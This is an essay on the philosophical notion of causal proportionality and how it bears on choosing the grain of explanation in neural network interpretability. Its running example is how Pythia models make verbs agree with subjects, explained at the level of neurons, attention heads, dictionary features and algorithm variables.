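# Proportionality and explanatory grain in describing neural network computation

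## One behaviour, many true explanations

Some philosophers require causal explanations to be proportional, meaning that the cited cause should include enough detail to account for its effect and no more. Stephen Yablo introduced this requirement in 1992, in a paper on how mental states can cause anything, and James Woodward later included it in his account of causation. Proportionality matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because researchers can describe one computation at several grains, dividing the network's possible states more finely or more coarsely. They may cite single neurons, larger components, directions that a second network has learned, or the variables of a simple algorithm. Often all of these descriptions are true, and researchers still have to choose which to give.

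A competent language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Pythia-1b, a small open model, usually does. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested it on 192 pairs of such sentences. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and the model preferred the right verb for both sentences in 94.8% of the pairs. Why does the model choose "are"?

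One answer is in terms of neurons, the smallest units in the model. Ten of them respond strongly when the subject is a plural noun, and eight more, at the last word, raise or lower the probabilities of "are" and "is". Another is in terms of an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Head 7 in layer 13 moves the subject's number (singular or plural) from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model computes its next word.

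Another answer uses features, the entries of a learned dictionary. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) explained the same behaviour this way in Pythia-70M, a smaller model from the same family. They found features that detect the subject's number, features that mark the start of the phrase between subject and verb, and features that promote singular or plural verb forms. The shortest answer cites a variable like one a programmer would write into an algorithm. It records whether the subject is singular or plural, and here its value is plural. Yao and colleagues found that a single dimension of the head's output carries this variable.

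### How the model gets from "keys" to "are"

Pythia-1b is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (in this example, whole words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. In Pythia-1b the list has 2,048 entries. It begins as an encoding of the token itself, and each of the model's 16 layers then adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step as

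rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the vector after layer i, aᵢ is what the layer's attention heads add and mᵢ is what its feed-forward part, the MLP, adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At "cabinet", a head computes a weight for each position up to that point, forms a weighted average of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to the residual stream at "cabinet". Pythia-1b has eight heads in each layer, 128 in all.

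In this model, the MLP in each layer has 8,192 neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector, learned in training, by this activation and adds the result to the stream. So a neuron can push the stream only along one line, and the activation sets how far. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) describe a clear example from another model, Gemma 2B. Neuron 2069 in layer 13 has an output vector that favours "are" and "were". When its activation is negative, which that model's design allows, the neuron favours "is" and "has" instead.

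Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). How much trouble this causes in practice is disputed. A common hypothesis is that polysemanticity results from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, so that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

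The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network, and researchers train it to rewrite an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

where the v's are directions from a large learned dictionary, b is a constant, and only a few of the f's differ from zero on any one input. Each direction is a dictionary feature. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as the vector has numbers. Their error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x, so an explanation in features describes an approximation to the network, plus a remainder that nobody has put into words.

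A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The parts can be neurons, attention heads or features. For example, the 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b form a circuit.

### Patching as an intervention

To show that a part is responsible for a behaviour, researchers mostly rely on activation patching. An experimenter runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and stores its activations. They then run it on "The key to the cabinet", overwrite one component's activation with the stored value, and let everything downstream recompute. If the model now leans towards "are", that component was carrying something that matters to the verb. Marks and colleagues write the effect as

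m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where m measures the model's preference between the two verbs on input x, a is the component's activation and a′ is the value from the other sentence. The "do" marks that the experimenter has set the value from outside.

Yao and colleagues turned this into two scores, sufficiency and necessity. Both use the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. On undisturbed sentences this averaged 3.48, which makes the right verb roughly thirty times as probable as the wrong one. Changing the subject itself from singular to plural, or the reverse, would take the figure to −3.48, a fall of 6.96. Patching only the 18 neurons and the head took it to −2.29, a fall of 5.77. Sufficiency is the second fall as a percentage of the first, here 83%. For necessity, they replaced the same activations with averages over many sentences, which removed the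 circuit's information about the particular subject, and measured how much of the original 3.48 disappeared.

| What the experimenters changed | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Head 7 of layer 13, with every neuron in the MLP layers along its route | 83% | 88% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| One dimension of the head's output | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions of the head's output | −4.5% | −3.3% |

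Patching closely matches what philosophers call an intervention, which is a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. In the standard example, a barometer's reading goes along with storms because air pressure drives both, but turning the needle by hand will not cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists Woodward's conditions for an intervention. The change must cut the variable off from its usual causes. It must not reach the effect by another route, as happens in a drug trial when the act of handing out pills makes patients feel better. It must also not result from anything that influences the effect in some other way, and it must leave the effect's other causes unchanged. Medical researchers spend heavily to approximate these conditions, but an experimenter can meet them with almost no effort by overwriting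 one number in a running program.

### Why the causal test does not choose a grain

On Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives this as the minimal test. The change may depend on background circumstances, and a single change to X in a single setting is enough to meet the test.

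The test usefully separates the barometer from the air pressure, and in a network it separates activations that merely correlate with a behaviour from those that influence it. But it doesn't single out one grain of explanation. The head passes, and so does the subject's number. Any one of the 18 neurons passes if changing it moves the probability of "are" by a thousandth. The complete residual stream at "cabinet" after the last layer also passes. Replacing it with the vector from the other sentence always gives that sentence's output, because the model computes its prediction from the final vector alone. Citing the final vector's value therefore gives a true causal explanation of every word the model has ever produced, but one of little value.

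Score alone is not a good way to choose between these explanations. The top row of the table has the best scores, but it includes about 115,000 neurons, some 6,000 times as many as the circuit below it, for a gain of five percentage points. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also point out that patching and ablation support claims about how an edit affects a chosen measure over the prompts tested, but do not show that one has found *the* mechanism. Yao and colleagues do not present their circuit as the complete mechanism, since a second head, in layer 15, also carries some of the signal.

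The choice still has consequences, and one shows up in the model's training history. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b already chose the right verbs in 99% of pairs, but two heads in layer 15 were carrying almost all of the number information. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important. An explanation that cites this head is therefore true of the finished model but not of the model early in training, even though its behaviour was much the same. "Because the subject was plural" is true at both times, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which part to edit.

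Choosing among the grains requires a rule beyond the minimal test, and it is not obvious that interventionists have the right one. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that their account favours explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are nearly empty. Proportionality is the main candidate for the rule.

### The pigeon, and two senses of "level"

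Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because it was red, or because it was scarlet? Both properties pass the minimal test, since changing the target to green would have removed both and stopped her from pecking. But "scarlet" seems the worse answer because, as Woodward explains in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality*, it leaves out that she would also have pecked at other shades of red. "Because it was coloured" is too broad, since she would have ignored a blue target.

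Red is a determinable, or general property, and scarlet is one of its determinates, a specific way of being red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* distinguishes this from having an additional property alongside red. Yablo thought it obvious that red and scarlet do not compete as causes, so we can still ask which is better to cite.

The last two rows of the table resemble the pigeon example. The head's output in Pythia-1b is a list of 256 numbers. Its exact value corresponds to scarlet, and its position along one dimension corresponds to red. Patching that one dimension affected the verb slightly more than patching all 256 did, and patching the other 255 had almost no effect. The less detailed description of the head's state therefore accounts for the full effect.

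Attention heads are bigger than neurons, but they are not related to neurons as red is to scarlet. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, separates two senses of "part". A hand is part of a body because it takes up some of the body's space. Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it because, if we leave out the manner, the drinking remains, in the same place and at the same time. Moving from part to whole changes how much of the system one cites. Yablo applies his proportionality requirement to the difference between coarse and fine, which is a difference in how much detail one gives about whatever one has cited.

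The neurons and the head in Pythia-1b are separate components on one route. Ten neurons act before the head and eight after it, so citing the head instead of the neurons picks out a different part of the route, much like explaining Sophie's peck by her optic nerve instead of her eye. Going from the exact activations of the ten neurons to "the subject is plural" is a change of grain, because many patterns of activation would count as plural. Dictionary features can be viewed in either way. The fact that a plural-noun feature is active is coarser than the exact vector the feature helps make up, but the feature is also a part of that vector, as one term in a sum. People who work on these models use the word "level" both for differences between components and for differences in grain, and an argument about one may not apply to the other.

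Anyone choosing a grain, or judging someone else's choice, therefore needs a statement of proportionality that is precise enough to apply and can withstand the objections to it. They also need to specify the explanandum (the thing to be explained) and its contrast, because why the model wrote "are" rather than "is" may call for a different cause from why it wrote "are" rather than "were". It makes sense to compare neurons, features, heads and algorithm variables against the evidence only after both are settled. The intended use of the explanation should be considered last, because someone who wants to edit the model and someone who wants to predict its behaviour on new sentences may have good reason to stop at different grains.

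## Stating the requirement that causes fit their effects

Philosophers have defined "neither too specific nor too general" in at least five ways. Under each definition, "red" is a better choice than "scarlet" or "coloured" for the cause of Sophie's peck. But the definitions differ in what they require a candidate cause to be compared with and in whether they count surplus detail as a fault, so they can give different results for a neural network.

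### Yablo's definition and screening off

Yablo's definition has two halves, one against too much detail and one against too little. As Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, sets it out, a property C is proportional to an effect E if and only if:

1. for every determinable of C, if it had obtained without C, E would not have occurred; and
2. for every determinate of C, if C had obtained without it, E would still have occurred.

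If C is the target's redness, it passes both halves. Being coloured is a determinable of red, and Sophie would not have pecked if the target had been coloured but not red. Scarlet is a determinate of red, and she would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet. Scarlet therefore fails the first half, because red is one of its determinables and would have been enough on its own. Being coloured fails the second half, because the target also had to be red for her to peck.

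Yablo also states the idea in terms of screening off. One candidate cause x screens off another candidate y from an effect e when

(x and not y) > e

where ">" stands for "if that had been so, this would have been so". If Suzy screams while throwing a rock at a window, her throw screens off her scream from the breaking of the glass, because a silent throw would have broken it too. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, which uses this example, restates Yablo's two halves with the same notion. A cause is *required* for its effect if none of its determinables screens it off, and *enough* for its effect if it screens off all of its determinates. Red screens off scarlet, while "coloured" does not screen off red.

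The survey also gives a probabilistic version, which suits language models because they output probabilities. In this version, x screens off y if, given x, adding y does not change the probability of e.

An experimenter can test for screening off by holding the coarse property fixed and changing everything else about the state. Yao and colleagues ran nearly this test when they patched all but one dimension of head 7's output, and the verb preference hardly changed. For the sentences they tested, the head's position along the unpatched dimension nearly screens off its exact output.

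### Present with the cause, absent without it

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, do without determinables. They say that the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

- (i) every relevantly similar situation that has F also has G; and
- (ii) every relevantly similar situation that lacks F also lacks G.

Red meets both conditions. Crimson, the shade in their example, fails (ii) because Sophie also pecks at other reds. "Coloured" fails (i) because she ignores blue. They apply the same test to a drug that cures patients at 150 mg or more. If a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers, a dose of at least 150 mg made the difference. "A dose above 50 mg" fails (i), since 100 mg would not have worked, and "a dose of exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), since 200 mg would have.

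Another of their examples is closer to a neural network. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for things. A program used the firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so many patterns can realise one intention. If a monkey had formed the same intention through a slightly different pattern, it would still have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the intention can therefore be the cause of the reaching while the exact firing pattern is not.

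Condition (i) needs an adjustment to David Lewis's usual theory of "if" sentences. On that theory, "if F, then G" is true when G holds in the situations with F that are most like the actual one, and the actual situation is more like itself than any other situation is. Sophie's target was in fact coloured and she pecked, so "if it were coloured, she would peck" would automatically be true, and condition (i) could never rule out a cause for being too general. List and Menzies therefore count other situations as equally close if they differ from the actual one only in ways that do not matter.

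Whether a cause meets these conditions depends heavily on which situations count as relevant. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, imagines a box that holds one crimson disc and one blue one. Scientists draw the crimson disc at random, and Sophie pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked, so crimson meets both conditions. Yablo's definition still rejects crimson, because it depends on what Sophie would have done with a disc that was red but not crimson, whether or not the box contained one.

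Patching experiments on matched pairs of sentences have the same structure as Jäger's box. Each sentence in the Pythia-1b experiment had a single partner. If the partner's activations are the only relevant alternative, the head's exact output covaries with the verb just as closely as the subject's number does, and List and Menzies's conditions cannot separate the two. To separate them, an experimenter has to add alternatives that correspond to the missing shades of red, for example by patching in the head's output from many other sentences with plural subjects.

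### The most general cause that still suffices

Strevens (2008) reaches a similar requirement in *Depth* without using the word "proportionality". On his account, a good explanation leaves out every causal detail that affects only how something happened, not whether it happened. This leaves the least detailed causal story that still makes the outcome certain or highly probable.

Strevens's procedure starts from a detailed model, a set of true statements that entail the outcome. The derivation has to mirror part of the process that produced the outcome, according to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Strevens then looks for the more abstract version of this model that does best on generality, accuracy and cohesion (roughly, that the different ways of satisfying the description work alike). If the detailed model says "Sophie, trained as she was, saw a scarlet target",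 it still entails the peck after "scarlet" is changed to "red", but not after "red" is changed to "coloured", so the abstraction stops at "red".

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* condenses this into a definition: c is proportional to e if c is causally sufficient for e and no determinable of c is. The definition doesn't require the effect to be absent when the cause is absent. Suppose Sophie also pecks whenever someone tickles her chin. Red is still the most general property of the target that suffices for her pecking, provided we don't allow "red or accompanied by tickling" as a determinable of red. Red meets List and Menzies's version only if we also exclude situations in which someone tickles her.

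Neural networks often contain a backup cause, like the tickling, because a second component can carry the same information as the first. In Pythia-1b, a head in layer 15 carries some of the number signal alongside head 7. Such backups don't matter if the definition requires only that the cause be sufficient for the effect. If it also requires that the effect disappear without the cause, a component with a backup will score lower unless the experimenter disables the backup or excludes it from the relevant situations.

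### Woodward's P and its replacement

Woodward works with variables. A variable is a set of alternative values, such as {red, not red}, and a causal claim says how one variable depends on another. His 2010 condition, P, describes an ideal that a causal claim may approach more or less closely. The effect should depend systematically on the cause under interventions, and the description of this dependence should:

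- (a) convey, explicitly or implicitly, accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect will occur; and
- (b) convey nothing more, so that the description does not distinguish states of the cause that leave the effect the same.

The variable {red, not red} meets both clauses for Sophie. The variable {scarlet, not scarlet} fails (a), because "not scarlet" covers crimson, which she pecks at, and blue, which she doesn't. The variable {coloured, not coloured} also fails (a), because "coloured" covers both crimson and blue. A variable with a separate value for every shade can meet (a), but it fails (b), because changing the target from scarlet to crimson doesn't change what she does.

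Woodward abandoned P after Franklin-Hall pointed out that the two-valued variable {scarlet, cyan} satisfies it, and after Shapiro and Sober described a case that counts against clause (b). His replacement, P*, applies when several causal claims about the same effect use different variables and all pass the minimal interventionist test for causation. Woodward says that, other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that "more fully represent or exhibit" how that effect depends on its causes.

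The scarlet claim passes that test, which requires only that *some* intervention would change the effect. A stricter version would require the effect to change under *every* intervention that takes the target from scarlet to not scarlet. The claim would then be false, since some of those interventions leave the target red. Woodward uses the lenient version but thinks little depends on the choice, because even claims that pass the strict test can be uninformative about other values of the cause.

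If the scarlet claim is true, its defect is what Woodward calls *omission*, the failure to represent a dependence that exists. "She pecked because it was scarlet" leaves out the pigeon's response to the other reds. Woodward distinguishes this from *falsity*, which is claiming a dependence that does not exist. As he explains on The Brains Blog, "She pecks at coloured targets" is false in this sense because she won't peck at just any coloured target. Standard interventionist requirements already exclude falsity, so what proportionality adds is that omission also counts as a fault.

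How well a causal claim satisfies P* depends on how much it omits. A claim that cites "scarlet or crimson" omits fewer reds than one that cites scarlet, so it satisfies P* better, though not as well as one that cites red. Woodward takes this as a further reason not to make proportionality a condition of truth, since truth, unlike completeness, does not come in degrees.

P and P* agree about red and scarlet, but they part over the two variables in the lower rows of this table.

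| Cause variable for Sophie's peck | Verdict of P | Verdict of P* |
|---|---|---|
| Red or not red | Meets (a) and (b) | Exhibits the full dependence |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | Fails (a) | Omits the other reds |
| Scarlet or cyan, no other values | Meets (a) and (b) | Omits every other colour |
| Every shade, with a rule saying which produce a peck | Fails (b) | Exhibits the full dependence |

The last row shows why P* permits coarse variables without requiring them. Someone who records the exact shade and adds the rule "these shades produce a peck, those do not" has given all the information that "red" gives. Their description is longer than necessary, but nothing in it is false.

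Hitchcock (2021), in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, gives a case in which the finer variable seems better. A hook that holds up to 20 pounds gives way under a 32-pound picture. One could say that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds. One could also write

W = 32, F = g(W)

where W is the weight in pounds and g(W) is 1, meaning that the picture falls, for any weight above 20, and 0 otherwise. The equations separate what happened from how the outcome depends on it. Hitchcock prefers them because W also helps explain what it costs to ship the picture and whether he can lift it, whereas "more than 20 pounds" is useful for little except this hook. Woodward, replying to him, accepts that the equations capture the dependence equally well. He adds that proportionality still tells us when we may stop, because we need no more detail than the effect depends on.

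The condition under which we may stop is what Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Fine-grained variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on a coarse variable, when three things hold:

- interventions on the coarse variable can change the effect;
- interventions on the fine-grained variables can change it too; and
- once the coarse variable has a fixed value, no intervention on the fine-grained variables that respects this value changes the effect.

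The target's exact shade is conditionally irrelevant to whether Sophie pecks, given that the target is red. Woodward presents conditional irrelevance as a generalisation of Yablo's screening off. He stresses that *all* the fine-grained variation within the coarse state must make no difference, which is a stronger requirement than having several fine-grained states behind one coarse state. Finding many activation patterns in Pythia-1b that count as "plural subject" is therefore not enough, because every such pattern must also lead to the same preference between the verbs, or close to it.

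*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* objects that P* seems to undermine any preference for generality, because it lets the fine description tie with the coarse one. This seems right about the bare condition, and P* is less useful than Yablo's account for anyone who wants a rule that always selects a single grain. In practice, the word "exhibit" restores some of the advantage of coarse variables, because Woodward applies P* only to explanations that someone can actually display, not to those merely derivable in principle. He recalls that Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Pythia-1b's weights likewise determine every verb it will produce, but a list of about a billion numbers does not exhibit how the verb depends on the subject. The exact output of head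 7 ties with "plural" only once somebody has written down the rule for which outputs favour "are".

### Truth, explanatory worth or aptness

Suppose someone claims that the exact output of head 7, all 256 numbers, caused Pythia-1b to prefer "are". If the output's position along one dimension screens off the full output, so that the other details make no difference once that position is fixed, then the claim names a cause that is too specific to be proportional to its effect. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such a claim.

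List and Menzies treat proportionality as a condition for a causal claim to be true, so they would call a disproportionate claim false. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* groups Strevens, David Papineau and Lei Zhong with them. This reading is attractive in the debate over mental causation because, if a fully detailed brain state is too specific to be the cause of an action, it cannot displace the intention as the cause.

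The truth reading also has problems. Its defenders have to treat the target's being red and its being scarlet as two different candidate causes, since a single event cannot both cause the peck and fail to cause it. They also seem forced to deny that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, because another poison would have killed him too. In *Halfway Proportionality*, Vaassen (2022) responds by keeping only half of the requirement as a condition of truth, the half that says a cause must be enough for its effect.

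Yablo's own position is less clear. The survey says that people credit him with the truth reading by mistake. In 1992 he denied that proportionality was necessary for causation and said only that we should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidates. But in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* he writes that c causes e "only if" c meets the condition, which states a necessary condition. Calling the attribution a mistake therefore seems too strong.

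Woodward, Brad Weslake and Neil McDonnell accept that the head's exact output caused the preference, but they think this claim explains the preference less well than one about the subject's number. In Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward (2021) calls greater proportionality a defeasible reason for preferring a claim, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it.

Donald Davidson held an earlier and stricter view of this kind. Suppose a bridge collapses when a bolt snaps suddenly, but could have shifted its load safely if the bolt had given way gradually. For Davidson, the bolt's snapping and its snapping suddenly are the same event, but only the description that mentions suddenness explains the collapse. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit separated cause from explanation in another way. On their view, Fred's cough may have caused a conductor's annoyance, but the general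 fact that *someone* coughed explains it.

Thomas Bontly argues that overly specific causal claims break a conversational norm. We expect speakers to say as much as their listeners need and no more, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. A researcher who cites all 256 numbers suggests that all 256 mattered, and if they did not, the claim is true but misleading. Cei Maslen doubts that the specific claim always gives more information than the general one. If a cause has to suffice for its effect, "because it was red" tells us that any shade of red would have been enough, which "because it was scarlet" does not tell us. Maslen's alternative assumes that a causal claim is true if some relevant contrast makes it true. Being scarlet *rather than blue* did cause the peck, but listeners may take the speaker to mean scarlet *rather than crimson*, and that difference did not cause it.

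The explanatory reading is the most useful of these for someone who studies networks. Patching shows that changing an activation changes the output, which satisfies Woodward's minimal test whether or not the activation is described at a good grain. On the truth reading, researchers would have to withdraw such a result once someone found a coarser variable that screened off the activation. On the conversational reading, they would have a reason to word their results carefully but little reason to look for the coarser variable.

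### Which versions need determinables

Yablo's definition and the sufficiency version both compare a cause with its own determinables, and Yablo's also compares it with its determinates. Yablo considers a stronger demand, superproportionality, which compares every candidate with every other, and argues that almost nothing would satisfy it. If each candidate has a 50% chance of screening off any other, the chance that no candidate satisfies the demand is 56% with two candidates, 82% with three and 98% with five.

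A cause also normally works through intermediate steps, and each step tends to screen off the one before. Without the restriction to determinables and determinates, proportionality would therefore tend to select the last step as the cause. In Pythia-1b, this would eliminate the early neurons and then the attention head, leaving at most some property of the final vector.

To state the requirement, List and Menzies need only a property that can be present or absent and a set of relevantly similar situations. They avoided Yablo's formulation because it treats mental states as determinables of brain states, a view rejected by many philosophers who accept that the mental depends on the physical. Woodward's P and P* need only variables, and he intended P to cover causes that are not related to each other as red is to scarlet.

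Many choices in interpretability need this wider scope. The exact output of a head and its position along one dimension are related roughly as scarlet is to red, but a neuron and a dictionary feature usually are not. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, a critique of Yablo's view of the mind, determinates of one determinable must exclude each other, as scarlet and crimson do. But several neurons can contribute to one feature at the same time, and a neuron and a feature can each be active without the other. Neither is a more specific form of the other, so Yablo's definition does not determine whether the neuron is too specific a cause compared with the feature.

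We can use P* to compare them by checking which one shows more of how the verb depends on what happens inside the network. The two are still not independent. Woodward counts variables as fully distinct only if every combination of their values is possible, but when researchers train a dictionary on a layer's neurons, the activations of those neurons together fix the value of every feature. An experimenter therefore cannot change the feature without changing at least one neuron. The experimenter can, however, hold the feature's value fixed, vary the neurons in ways consistent with that value, and see whether the model still prefers "are".

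## Objections to proportionality and what survives them

Proportionality ranks candidate causes, so the result depends on which candidates are compared. Several objections add a candidate that nobody would seriously cite and show that it ranks as high as red, or higher. Franklin-Hall uses this strategy to build a dilemma for Woodward's original condition P.

### The scarlet–cyan variable and the near-empty cause

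Her first candidate is a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect. P requires only this one-to-one match, and {red, not red} can't match any better. Similarly, suppose a pigeon pecks whenever it has at least 20 grams on its back, and someone loads it with 30 grams. The variable {30 grams, 10 grams} satisfies P just as well as {20 grams or more, less than 20 grams}. Franklin-Hall's general method is to pair the exact state of the system just before the event with any other exact state that would have led to a different outcome. The matched sentences in a patching experiment, like the two discs in Jäger's box, already provide such a variable.

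The variable {scarlet, cyan} leaves out every other colour, so the natural repair is to add exhaustivity, which requires the values of the cause variable to cover all the relevant ways the effect could come about or fail to. This favours {red, not red}, which also covers crimson, green and purple. But suppose Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum electrically. A variable with the values "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these" still matches pecking one to one, and it covers more possibilities than {red, not red}. Exhaustivity therefore favours this disjunctive variable over red, for the same reason that it favoured red over scarlet.

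The difficulty is general, because nearly every event could have come about in more than one way. In Franklin-Hall's ecological example, rabbits become scarce after a boom in foxes. Adding exhaustivity makes the foxes a worse explanation than "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens". That statement is true, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about what happened to the rabbits. The equivalent for Pythia-1b would be "something inside the network favoured 'are'".

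Franklin-Hall argues that preferring stable relationships, which need few background conditions, does not rule out the disjunction. A red target makes Sophie peck only if there is light and the nerve from her eye is intact, while food might need moving air to carry its smell. The disjunction needs all these conditions, so it is less stable than red. But the conditions can be written into the cause: "a red target in good light with the nerve intact, or food in moving air, or …". This variable matches the effect, covers every possibility and needs no background conditions. She concludes that interventionists have to restrict which variables may enter the comparison, because at present they admit anything that can take two values.

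### Two interventionist replies

Woodward's replacement condition, P*, already deals with the scarlet–cyan variable. He thinks the disjunction of redness and tickling confuses different variables with different values of one variable. The values of one variable exclude each other, as a cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 kg and 20 kg. Redness and tickling are compatible, since an experimenter can show Sophie a red target, tickle her, do both or do neither, so they are separate variables, each with its own arrow to pecking. If someone blindfolds her, the target no longer affects her pecking, but tickling still does. A single combined variable cannot represent this difference, so it omits a dependence and satisfies P* less well than separate variables do.

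Franklin-Hall anticipated this kind of reply. She argues that if exhaustivity applies to a whole set of variables, someone could keep {scarlet, cyan} as the actual cause and let other variables cover the remaining possibilities, so red would lose its advantage. Woodward's criterion seems to rule this out, because the possible shades of one target exclude each other and so belong in a single variable.

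The criterion cannot forbid every combination of independent quantities, though. Temperature summarises the motions of molecules that can vary independently, and Woodward treats it as an exemplary coarse variable. He offers no general account of when merging is acceptable. In a network, a reasonable test is whether the separate quantities affect the outcome through a common route. If several neurons add to the same direction in the residual stream, later layers receive only the sum, and an experimenter can overwrite that sum directly. By contrast, the statement "Head 7 of layer 13 or the head in layer 15 carried a plural signal" combines heads that can affect the verb by different routes, because layer 14 receives the output of the first head but not of the second. It also hides what would happen if only one of them failed.

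Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends "because the target was red" by comparing what we can learn from each explanation about preventing the peck. For an interventionist, explaining an event means identifying interventions that would have changed it. "Because the target was red" includes everything in the scarlet–cyan explanation, since turning the target cyan is one way of making it not red, and it also covers the other colours. It also implies that changing the target to a colour other than red, and changing nothing else, would have stopped Sophie from pecking. We can't infer this from the disjunction "the target was red or someone tickled or fed her", because it leaves open whether changing the colour would have been enough.

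Blanchard therefore gives credit for exhaustivity only when the added circumstances exclude those already covered. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a window at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3" is better than "3.8 rather than 2" because it covers more of the rock's possible speeds. "Faster than 3, or a bomb exploded nearby" earns no further credit, because a nearby explosion doesn't exclude any of those speeds. A second principle, Specificity, makes the disjunction that includes tickling worse than "red" alone. Nobody was tickling the pigeon, so mentioning tickling wrongly suggests that preventing it might have prevented the peck.

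Both principles apply to single events, and Blanchard accepts that a list of all the causes is a good answer to the general question "Why do pigeons peck?" Similarly, someone who asks how Pythia-1b makes verbs agree may want to know every way it does so, but if they ask why it wrote "are" in one sentence, they want to know what caused it in that sentence.

A reviewer raised a harder case for Blanchard. Bridges connect four islands, and a round trip that crosses each bridge exactly once is impossible if any island has an odd number of bridges. In this case, two islands do. "At least one island has an odd number" seems to be a good explanation of why the trip is impossible, even though it is a disjunction of four facts. Blanchard keeps the general rule but says that a full explanation of this particular system also identifies the odd islands. "At least one of the ten plural-noun neurons was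 active" has the same form, so on his view a researcher should add which ones were active. Head 7's output can have only one position along a given dimension at a time, so its position is not a disjunction of this kind.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* objects that Blanchard's test may count many ordinary causes as disjunctive. "A red stimulus", for instance, could mean a red tile or a red shirt, and the colour of one does not constrain the colour of the other. Blanchard answers that the phrase refers to the particular object in front of the pigeon. This answer works for a tile, but network researchers often don't know in advance which components carry a signal, so they have to find out whether they are dealing with one variable or several.

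### Naturalness and cohesion

Other philosophers would exclude the disjunction because it groups things that don't belong together. They can appeal to naturalness, David Lewis's term for how well a property captures real similarities and differences in the world. Yablo suggests trading naturalness off against proportionality. According to Vaassen, a popular way to measure naturalness is by the length of a property's definition in a language that has names for only the most fundamental properties, with shorter definitions meaning more natural properties. Suppose Dougie wears a hat on weekdays and puts one on after his calendar shows Friday. "The calendar showed Friday, or a burglar forced him to wear a hat" needs a longer definition than "the calendar showed Friday", so it is less natural.

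Blanchard doubts that we could ever know which properties are natural. Franklin-Hall worries that philosophers would simply label as natural whatever variables scientists already use. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives this less weight, since theories of causation already rely on laws and other notions that are no less mysterious, but it reports a counterexample from Verónica Gómez Sánchez. Suppose a pigeon that pecks at red and at yellow sees a red target and pecks. Explaining the peck by saying that the target was red or yellow seems needlessly general. Now suppose physicists find that red and yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon that the pigeon's eye cannot distinguish from the rest. Being red or yellow would then be a more natural property, but the explanation would be no better.

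*Cohesive proportionality* (Rubenstein 2024) appeals instead to cohesion, which depends on how similar the cases covered by a cause are. Shades of red are similar to one another, while a red target and a tickle have little in common. Cohesion could be measured by average similarity, or by whether one can move gradually from any case to any other without leaving the set. Strevens applies the idea to the process that links cause and effect. If Sophie's brain processed dark and light reds very differently, "dark red" might not be too specific a cause.

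A cohesion requirement may be too strict if it bans all disjunctive causes, since Carolina Sartorio argues that some genuine causes are disjunctive. It is also unclear where the similarities that cohesion requires come from. Strevens locates them in fundamental physics, but Brian Weatherson objects that explanations in psychology or economics can be good even when the underlying physical processes have little in common. Rubenstein answers that higher-level spaces, such as the space of colours, have their own similarity structure.

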